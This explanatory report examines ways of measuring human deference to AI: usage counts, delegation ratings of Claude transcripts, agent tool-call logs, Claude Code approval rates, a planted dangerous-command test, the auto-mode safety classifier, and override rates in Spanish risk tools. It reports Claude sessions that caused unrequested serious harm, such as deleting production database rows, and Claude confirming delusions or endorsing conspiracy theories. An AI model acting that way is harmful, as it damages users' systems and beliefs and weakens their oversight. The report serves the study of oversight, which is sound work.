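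If one vote moves from the small party to a large one, the totals become 50, 49 and 1. The largest party can now change the result in six of the eight combinations, and each of the smaller parties can do so in only two. The party that still has 49 votes has half the power it had before.

A member's power can even rise as its share of votes falls. In 1958, Luxembourg had 1 of the 17 votes in the European Economic Community's weighted voting system, where a measure needed 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so the others could never total exactly 11, and Luxembourg could never affect the result. After new members joined in 1973, Luxembourg had 2 of 58 votes and a measure needed 41. Its share had fallen from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it could now affect the result, because the four largest members had 40 votes between them and Luxembourg's 2 would be enough to pass a measure.

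In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, New York's highest court accepted Banzhaf's argument. It held that a legislator's voting power should be judged by the ability to affect whether a measure passes, not by the number of votes. It also required the county boards in the case to supply computer analyses of their plans.

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace Banzhaf's measure to the British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, whose 1946 version closely resembles the agreement formula. Penrose measured power by how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. When everyone votes at random, a voter who can never affect the outcome still gets the desired result half the time, as Luxembourg would have done in 1958. If *q* is 0.5 in the agreement formula, *A* is the chance of being on the winning side and *d* is the chance that the voter's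 vote is decisive.

The comparison with AI has limits. Banzhaf's method treats all combinations of votes as equally likely and measures the power that the rules confer. Banzhaf acknowledged that a person's actual influence in a given election can differ. An AI system in an office usually has no vote, and its influence depends on how people treat its output, so listing combinations of votes would not measure it. But the voting example still shows that an exact count can differ from the power to affect a result, even when the rules are public and everyone's votes are known.

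### The case for usage counts

Usage counts are available quickly. Anthropic now samples Claude conversations often enough to show usage by the hour, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish results appeared the year after their surveys ended. A loss of authority that shows up in court cases or staff surveys may already be several years old. Counts also show where to look for such a loss. Handa and colleagues made a similar claim when they presented their data as a way to find "leading indicators of future impact".

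Trends might be more useful than measurements at a single time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control could escape notice until people have ceded authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting, or studies that follow the same systems over time, might detect gradual disempowerment before the worst effects. But it adds that this would require a clearer concept of what to detect, and calls for a formal framework to define it.

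Whether a rising count would be such a signal depends on what else changes. A rough formula for the weight of the decisions that AI changes is

*U* × *r* × (1 − *q*)*d* × *s*,

where *U* is the number of uses, *r* the number of decisions made with AI output per use, and *s* the average stakes of the decisions it changed. With 500 uses a week, one decision per use, *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9, AI changes 225 decisions. A rise in *U* tracks a rise in AI authority if everything else in the formula holds steady and the count covers the same activity throughout. None of these conditions is safe to assume.

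Coverage is the easiest to check. *The New Shape of Search* (2026), which studies how people combine web searches with AI assistants, could not observe use through mobile apps or programming interfaces (APIs). It also counted visits to assistants missing from its list, such as Grok and DeepSeek, as ordinary web browsing. If users move from a website to an app, this kind of count falls even if they use AI just as much. In Anthropic's data, coding is moving from the chat site to the API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026).

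A shift in use between channels can also create a trend in a combined figure. Anthropic's August 2025 automation shares were 49% for chat and 77% for business API records. If API records grew from one-fifth to one-half of a combined sample, the combined share would rise from 55% to 63%, even if people used each product the same way as before.

The number of decisions per use can rise or fall. If software puts four housing applications into each request, 250 uses produce 1,000 decisions. If *q* and *d* stay the same, AI changes 450 of them, twice as many as before, even though the usage count has halved. Agents that complete long tasks from a single instruction could have the same effect.

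Stakes may fall as use spreads. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 and 19% three months later, and The Decoder reports that usage became simpler as it became more varied. Using AI more for recipes and holiday plans would raise *U* and lower *s*. Repeating Shao and colleagues' ratings at regular intervals, with the same model and definitions, could show whether such a shift is happening.

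The behaviour of the person who decides is the hardest condition to secure. If uses double to 1,000 but caseworkers learn where the system goes wrong, and *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.45, AI still changes 225 decisions. Deference can also rise while use stays flat. On Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior checks less as a subordinate becomes more reliable, so an office that adopted AI two years ago could cede more authority to it each year without using it more. A better system might also agree more often with what its users would have decided anyway, which raises *q* and leaves fewer decisions for AI to change.

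Usage counts are a good guide to where to investigate. If use of AI in benefit offices triples in a year, that is a good reason to go to those offices, record what staff would decide unaided, and insert known errors to see who stops them. But usage counts are unproven as an early warning of deference to AI. Relying on them for that would require evidence that past rises in use came before rises in deference, which can't be gathered without the deference data that the counts were supposed to replace.

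### Low counts and high counts

Roughly 80% of US firms reported no AI use in the Census Bureau's survey. This could mean that the worry about lost authority is exaggerated, but the worry could still be justified if the firms that do use AI decide who gets credit, insurance and housing. If only one business in a town of 50 uses AI, and it is a lender that handles 70% of the town's mortgages, the adoption rate is 2%, but most home buyers still depend on how the lender's staff treat the AI's output.

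High usage counts don't show that people are handing their decisions to AI. In principle, every ChatGPT user could be asking for explanations, drafts and second opinions while still making all their own decisions. Some may even have gained influence by using it to win disputes with landlords or employers.

Even an accurate measurement of widespread deference would not establish that people had been permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. An office where *d* is 0.9 may be able to replace its system next month and return to assessing claims by hand, while an office where *d* is 0.3 may have a ten-year contract and no staff left who remember how to do that work.

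## Ratings of delegation made from chat transcripts and agent logs

A company that stores its users' conversations can count them, and it can also have a model read each one and judge how much the user delegated. A *transcript rating* is a score that a classifier gives to a recorded interaction. Shao and colleagues' ratings of stakes are an example, but they describe the task a person brought. Anthropic has also published ratings of delegation, which come closer to measuring decision authority because they depend on what the user and Claude wrote to each other.

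### Claude's autonomy on a scale of 1 to 5

In January 2026, Anthropic added a score for "AI autonomy" to its Economic Index. Appel and colleagues define it as the degree to which users delegate decision-making to Claude. A Claude model reads an anonymised conversation and rates it from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

The autonomy score distinguishes delegating a task from delegating judgement, while the Index's automation share combines the two. The request "Translate this paragraph into French" counts as automation because the user hands over the whole task, but its autonomy is low because Claude has little to decide. Business API records count as automation more often than Claude.ai conversations do, yet in November 2025 Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Countries with more Claude use per person tended to have lower autonomy scores, though Appel and colleagues found no significant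 relationship among US states.

The average delegation rating across a million Claude.ai conversations was 3.4. Requests for help with software and with everyday personal tasks both averaged 3.5, so the average gives little idea of what people were delegating. Appel and colleagues claim only "directional accuracy" for their new measures, meaning that conversations with higher scores probably involve more delegation, but no single score is exact. To test the classifier, they compared its ratings with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. For business records, they used internal and synthetic data instead.

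By June 2026, Anthropic could compare delegation across its products, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, such as writing blog posts, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code sessions also run on the most capable models far more often, but when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model, but people who choose Claude Code may already be more willing to delegate.

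An average gap of 0.37 points could come from different patterns. Perhaps 37 of every 100 sessions scored one point higher and the rest scored the same. Alternatively, about 12 might have scored three points higher, which would mean that a small group of people had handed over far more than everyone else.

The score measures how much latitude Claude has in making something, which differs from authority over what happens to it. According to Anthropic, apps, websites, games and presentations involve the most autonomy, while calculations and translations involve the least. A baker who asks for a website may leave the layout, colours and wording to Claude, then decide not to publish it. Claude has a lot of latitude in designing the site but no authority over the bakery's business. An asylum officer who can't read an applicant's language may decide the case on a translation. The translation would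 score near the bottom of the scale, but it could settle the case if it made a threat sound like an insult.

### Human involvement in a million agent actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied agents, which it defines as AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (individual uses of a tool) from customers' API traffic. Claude read each call in context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged how risky it was and whether a human was involved.

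In 73% of the calls, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

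Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement upper bounds because its classifier's errors were mostly overcounts. When the researchers checked its labels by hand, it was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A record can contain a person's words even though nobody is directing the agent, as when an agent screens users' posts for a moderation service. If one in five of the "human in the loop" labels were wrong, the true share with human involvement would be 58% instead of 73%.

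However, 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in the record. Suppose an insurer's agent assesses a claim and sends its recommendation to another program, where an employee approves or rejects it. The API record would contain no sign of the employee, and a researcher who checked the label against that record would agree with it. Anthropic acknowledges that people may later review the work of agents that appear to act alone. The share of actions that a person reviews could therefore be higher or lower than 73%.

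The records also do not show what the actions led to. In one group of calls, Claude was executing cryptocurrency trades for profit. These calls averaged 7.7 for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10, a different scale from the Index's. Anthropic cannot tell whether any of the trades went through, since a customer could have been running a simulation. It also believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

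Anthropic warns that the sample overrepresents work with many sequential tool calls, and software engineering made up nearly half of it. If a supervised coding agent edits 99 files and an unsupervised lending agent rejects one applicant, 99% of the tool calls have a human in the loop, even though no human was involved in the loan decision. The 73% is a share of actions, so the share of decisions with a human in the loop could be quite different.

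For Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, so it also timed how long Claude worked before stopping. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn length can be measured without a classifier, but it is even weaker evidence of who makes decisions. A faster model shortens the turn without changing who decides, and a long turn may be spent carrying out a detailed plan the user wrote. The same study reports how often users approve actions automatically or interrupt Claude, which is evidence about users' behaviour.

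### Who decided what in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) contains the most direct attempt to rate who decides. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed every meaningful decision in each session and attributed it to the user or to Claude. It counted planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) separately from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

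This is more informative than a single autonomy score, because a user who leaves all the coding to Claude may still have made every decision that matters to them. The study also suggests that the amount of work an agent does is a poor guide to who is directing it, since a long chain of actions can follow from expert direction or from very little direction. In a typical session, each prompt led to about five actions by Claude when the user was a novice and 12 when the user was an expert. Anthropic concludes that people who know their subject can direct Claude to do more with each instruction. But Claude also took more actions, about 16 per prompt, when it made most of the planning decisions itself.

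Decisions are harder to attribute when Claude supplied the options. Anthropic's February study found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the user picks the second of three, a classifier could reasonably credit the user with a planning decision, even though Claude chose which options to offer. Shares of decisions also don't show how much each decision matters. Choosing a programming language and choosing which customers a program will turn away could each count as one decision.

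Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. It also left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity and probably the part where people make the fewest decisions during the work. The classifier is also hard to check, because a session may be too long and complex for a human's labels to serve as the correct answer.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

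The study *Who's in Charge?* deals with people who bring personal matters to Claude. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly rated *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own interest.

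A Claude model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three forms. The rates in the last column come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Form of potential | Moderate | Severe | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides made-up information | 1 in 1,300 |
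| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

The study's best-known result, the low rates of severe cases, understates how often people hand over individual decisions. Someone who lets Claude decide whether they should leave their spouse, and nothing else, would probably fall under moderate action distortion. Nearly 1 in 100 conversations (about 13,000) had moderate or severe action distortion potential, around 50 times the rate of severe cases alone. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one form, compared with less than 1% in software development.

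Rare categories are sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases it reported. The researchers compared their classifier with human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. *Who's in Charge?* warns against treating its rates as precise.

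The researchers identified *actualised* disempowerment by looking for signs in the conversation that the potential disempowerment had occurred. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. The classifier flagged actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualised action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. Those 270 were 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

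The 2% includes only users who acted, regretted it, and said so in the same conversation, so the other 98% did not necessarily turn out well. *Who's in Charge?* describes its actualised rates as a likely lower bound for this reason. But many of the 98% may have ignored Claude's advice, or followed it and been glad they did.

Even a perfect count of actualised cases would not measure deference, because the researchers treat deference as harmless unless it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that go against the person's values. If someone planned to stay in a job, resigned because Claude recommended it, and later found that the new job suited them far better, Claude's advice settled the decision but the person was not disempowered in the study's sense. A person who makes every decision without asking for advice can still be disempowered by acting on a false belief that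 Claude confirmed.

### Approval and the trend over time

*Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those that the classifier flagged as having moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three forms. The share was below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own, but it stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

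User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence either way about whether people have kept control of their decisions, partly because they may reasonably prefer a direct answer. The feedback applied to whole conversations, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a less directive reply. Anthropic notes that users generally asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and describes them as voluntarily ceding judgement.

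Approval could still influence future models, because companies use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested a *preference model*, which predicts which of several responses people would favour, on 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Claude wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so on these prompts the training signal neither encouraged Claude to take over decisions nor discouraged it.

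In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but *Who's in Charge?* could not establish why. People may have grown more comfortable raising personal problems, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, which would reduce complaints about errors and so raise the share of every other kind of feedback.

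### Why single transcripts confine the study to individuals

Privacy restrictions limited *Who's in Charge?* to analysing one transcript at a time, so the researchers chose a definition of situational disempowerment that could be applied to single transcripts. Under this definition, someone in prison can be empowered if they understand their circumstances and act on their own values. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis is instead about the circumstances themselves, specifically whether people still have effective ways to influence the economy and the state. *Who's in Charge?* describes the loss of such influence as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything it measured.

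Rating each transcript separately can hide patterns even in one person's use. A user who asks Claude to make 30 decisions in one long conversation might receive a severe rating for action distortion. If the same user opens a new conversation for each decision, the classifier might rate all 30 as moderate or mild. Patterns across people are even harder to find. If 1,000 hiring managers each ask for advice about one candidate, every conversation could look harmless even though Claude advised all of them against people with employment gaps, and the candidates would have no transcripts of their own to rate.

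Studying cumulative use requires other kinds of data. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used ethnographic data about 51 people who use chatbots every day. They noted that realistic evidence about cumulative use is scarce. Anthropic recommends adding interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials to its own approach.

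### How far ratings reach

Ratings could distinguish the two housing offices better than a count of their requests could. In the first office, Claude would choose only the wording of a letter, while in the second it would choose the names on the list. An autonomy score would probably be higher in the second office, and a classifier that attributed each decision would probably assign the initial selection of names to Claude. Ratings also capture some of what the person does with Claude's output, because users sometimes object or ask for changes before the conversation ends.

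Researchers could learn more about deference from transcripts than they have so far. A user who writes "I'm planning to turn the offer down, what do you think?" has stated a decision before seeing any advice. Researchers could select conversations like this in which Claude disagreed, and measure how often the user's plan had changed by the last message. This would give an approximate deference rate, at least for people who state their plans and report back.

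The transcript would still not show the final decision. It would be the same, and so would every rating made from it, whether the caseworker in the second housing office removed half the names or signed the list without reading it.

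## Approval and override records, and tests with planted errors

Some software records what people do after the AI produces its output. If the second housing office logged changes to its list of refusals, the log would show whether the caseworker approved all 40 names or struck out 12. Each name struck out is an *override*, a final decision that differs from the AI's output. But a caseworker who checks 40 files and agrees with every refusal leaves the same entries in the log as one who signs the list during a phone call.

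### Commands and plans in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

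If most prompts are safe, even careful users would approve most of them. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 30 commands that the user would not want to run. Someone who reads every prompt and rejects those 30 approves 97%. Someone who reads nothing and rejects 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the 30. Like any agreement rate, the approval rate doesn't show what the person would have decided alone. High approval rates also occur with human advice, which the US humanities endowment followed about 90% of the time.

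Users treated plans differently. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they do not simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. This doesn't prove that they study plans closely, because a plan gives them more to object to than, say, a command that lists the files in a folder. A plan combines many choices, and a user may reject it over one of them.

A user who argues over the plan and then approves the commands with little scrutiny may still decide everything they care about. At the two rejection rates, a session with one plan and 50 commands would average about 1.9 rejections, for a combined approval rate of 96%. That combined rate would not show how often users rejected plans.

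The 97% also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Someone who turns off all prompts gives up more control over individual commands than anyone who still answers them, but the approval rate doesn't count those commands.

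### A dangerous command among routine prompts

A *planted-error test* inserts a known wrong or dangerous output among ordinary ones to see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic had a research vendor run one with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it.

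Unlike the 97%, this result comes from a case with a known right answer. A developer who read and understood the command should have refused it, so approval is unlikely to reflect an independent judgement that the command was fine. The 86.4% approval rate is therefore close to a deference rate for this kind of case. Even if half of the testers lacked the skill to spot the danger and would have allowed the command after reading it carefully, the other half must still have approved it about 73% of the time.

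Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit would explain the drop, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the vendor placed the commands at random, part of it could be due to which testers got that far.

Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that the testers refused. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands, the same share as for dangerous ones, they did not distinguish between the two at all. If they refused 3%, like Claude Code's actual users, they were about four and a half times as likely to stop a dangerous command as a harmless one. They missed most of the dangerous commands in either case, but the false-alarm rate would show whether they stopped the others because they had read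 them.

The study also compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own code, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose company's database is at risk, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

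Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. Both are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend partly on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each group. People who choose auto mode may also do different work.

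Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. This changes who can veto individual commands. If most users approved dangerous commands anyway, they gave up little real authority when they stopped seeing approval prompts. Anthropic, which built the classifier, gained some control over what runs on its customers' machines. Customers can still switch modes, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

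### Interruptions as a form of control

Users can also control an agent by stopping it while it works. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

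One interpretation is that people hand over control as they get used to the product. Anthropic prefers another, that experienced users keep control but exercise it by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than by checking each step.

The two averages fit both interpretations. Suppose experienced users never interrupt the 40% of sessions that they auto-approve, but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 9%. It is also 9% if users interrupt 9% of turns in both kinds of session. Publishing a separate interruption rate for auto-approved sessions would show which interpretation is closer to the truth.

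Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people stopped Claude because they already had enough help. If the 32% figure also applies to experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about three turns out of 100.

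Anthropic gives other reasons for caution. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval is the default, so some of the later rise in auto-approval may come from users changing the setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusual, and may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

A fall in interventions is also ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have watched less closely or had less to correct. Researchers could investigate this by planting mistakes in auto-approved sessions and recording whether users interrupt, find the mistake in the finished work, or never notice it.

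### The 95% figures for VioGén and RisCanvi

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate her risk of further violence. An officer marks each of 35 indicators as present or absent, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection she receives. Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, reports in its external audit, *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), that officers keep the assigned level in 95% of cases. In its summary of the findings, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, Eticas infers that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

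The percentage does not establish this, because officers may have agreed with most of the levels. The system's rules are better evidence for the claim, because they let officers raise a level but not lower it. Suppose that in 100 cases officers would choose the same level as VioGén in 75, a higher one in five and a lower one in 20. They can raise the five but must leave the 20 unchanged, so the record shows that they kept 95% of VioGén's levels. The record would be the same if they had agreed with all 95.

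Officers also influence the level by deciding which indicators to mark as present. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful indicator and then have no reason to change the result. The override record would not show that judgement either.

In 2021, VioGén rated about 87% of active cases as negligible or low risk. Any officer may have agreed with many of these ratings, but mistakes in such cases can be fatal. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. This shows how much can depend on an officer's decision to raise the risk level, but not whether officers had suspected a higher risk and deferred to the score.

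The 95% figure is also from an old source, a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona that Eticas cites, although officials gave the New York Times a similar figure. The 2014 rate describes a much earlier version of the system. Police adopted a fifth version of the risk form in 2019, and Spain introduced VioGén-2 in October 2024 and a new operating protocol in July 2025 (Spanish government, 2025). Deference may also have changed for other reasons. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied more on automated results when the pandemic increased their workload.

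Eticas could not obtain the original data used to build and validate VioGén, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas's audit relied on limited information. In the English version of the audit, Eticas (2024) uses the 95% figure to argue that the law should require independent audits of such systems. The figure supports this more modest conclusion better, because if officers rarely change a result that determines a woman's protection, someone should find out why.

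Prisons in Catalonia have used a similar tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. It rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026). Prison staff use the rating in their evaluations, which judges consider when they rule on parole. About 100 staff members, called validators, check whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said that the rating matches the validators' decision in 95% of cases, "if not more", and that it guides the decision without dictating it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

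Critics have concluded the opposite. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm* suggests that staff accept the tool's evaluation by default in most cases. Martínez Cristóbal, in a legal and sociological study of both Spanish tools, argues that the tools have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated output despite evidence against it.

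Neither Camps's reassurance nor the critics' conclusion follows from the match rate. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of RisCanvi and found that people and the algorithm tend to agree on very low and very high risks. If most prisoners are clear cases, validators could match the tool 95% of the time even if they rarely deferred to it. The match rate would then be almost no evidence of how validators decide the difficult cases, where the tool's influence matters most.

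The match rate also concerns the risk level, not the decision on release. Camps points out that a person can be released despite a high rating or refused release despite a low one. The tool may still have influence after an override. If a validator lowers a rating but the original stays on file, a prosecutor could cite the original to oppose parole.

The rate also excludes prisoners without an assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had no current rating to accept or reject for these prisoners.

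The unresolved question of who decides affects prisoners. AlgorithmWatch reports that a prisoner would find it very hard to appeal against RisCanvi's output, because judges believe the prison administration made the decision.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a planted-error test. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. The fault fed the tool wrong information, so staff saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,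 worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did.

Staff overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and in 43% of those where it was wrong. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these choices. Of the cases investigated in this range, social workers offered services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others.

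The tool seems to have changed a substantial number of the hotline staff's decisions, even though they often overrode it. Before they had the tool, staff investigated 58% of the cases that it would have correctly labelled mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the types of calls that would explain the increase.

The 57% does not measure deference, because staff could be right to investigate even when the score was wrong. The caller may have described something alarming that the score did not reflect. In the Claude Code test, by contrast, every approval of the planted command was a mistake. The Allegheny result is stronger in another way, because the staff were making real decisions about children and nobody had designed the errors to be easy to spot.

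The official status of a recommendation is a poor guide to how often people follow it. Allegheny hotline staff followed a "mandatory" label two-thirds of the time, while in 95% of cases Spanish police kept a level they were free to raise. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the hotline staff could consult the original records as well as the call, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well.

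### Planting errors in public decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues write that a randomised field trial of such errors would be unethical. Deliberately showing staff a false score could leave a child in danger. But a test can avoid this harm if the error goes no further than the reviewer, as in the Claude Code study. A housing office could invent 20 applicants who clearly qualify for support, add them to the caseworker's list of recommended refusals over several months, and delete them before any letters go out.

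The office would also need to record how often the caseworker strikes out correct refusals, because a caseworker who removes half of all names at random would stop about ten of the 20 planted errors without reading anything. Some planted errors should be subtle, such as a miscalculated income, because a reviewer who notices a missing date of birth may still overlook the mistakes that the system usually makes. Planted errors must be rare enough that staff do not start reading more carefully to find them.

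A caseworker who stops 18 of 20 wrongful refusals planted as a test, and leaves nearly all the correct refusals in place, is reviewing the system's recommendations, even if 97% of the real ones go through unchanged. Even catching every planted error would not show who set the criteria for refusal, or which applications never reached the caseworker.

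## Experiments that measure how far AI advice changes decisions

Override logs don't record what people would have decided without the AI. In an experiment, the same or comparable people decide similar cases with and without the advice. Researchers can then estimate the deference rate by comparing the two sets of decisions.

Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable. If judges choose when to look at a risk score, they may look mainly in hard cases, and any difference in their decisions could come from the cases. Randomly choosing which cases come with a score makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in decisions that is too large to be luck must come from the score.

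### The weight of advice

Many laboratory experiments measure each person before and after the advice. In the design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses, a participant makes an initial prediction, sees the AI's prediction and then makes a final one. When the predictions are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

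Suppose an insurance assessor expects a repair to cost $4,000, an AI system estimates $6,000, and the assessor settles on $5,500. The weight of advice is 1,500/2,000, or 0.75, because the assessor moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the AI had also estimated $4,000, the weight would be undefined.

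Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If every participant moves halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, the average is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if half the participants adopt the AI's estimate and the other half ignore it, but in that case the AI has determined half of the final estimates.

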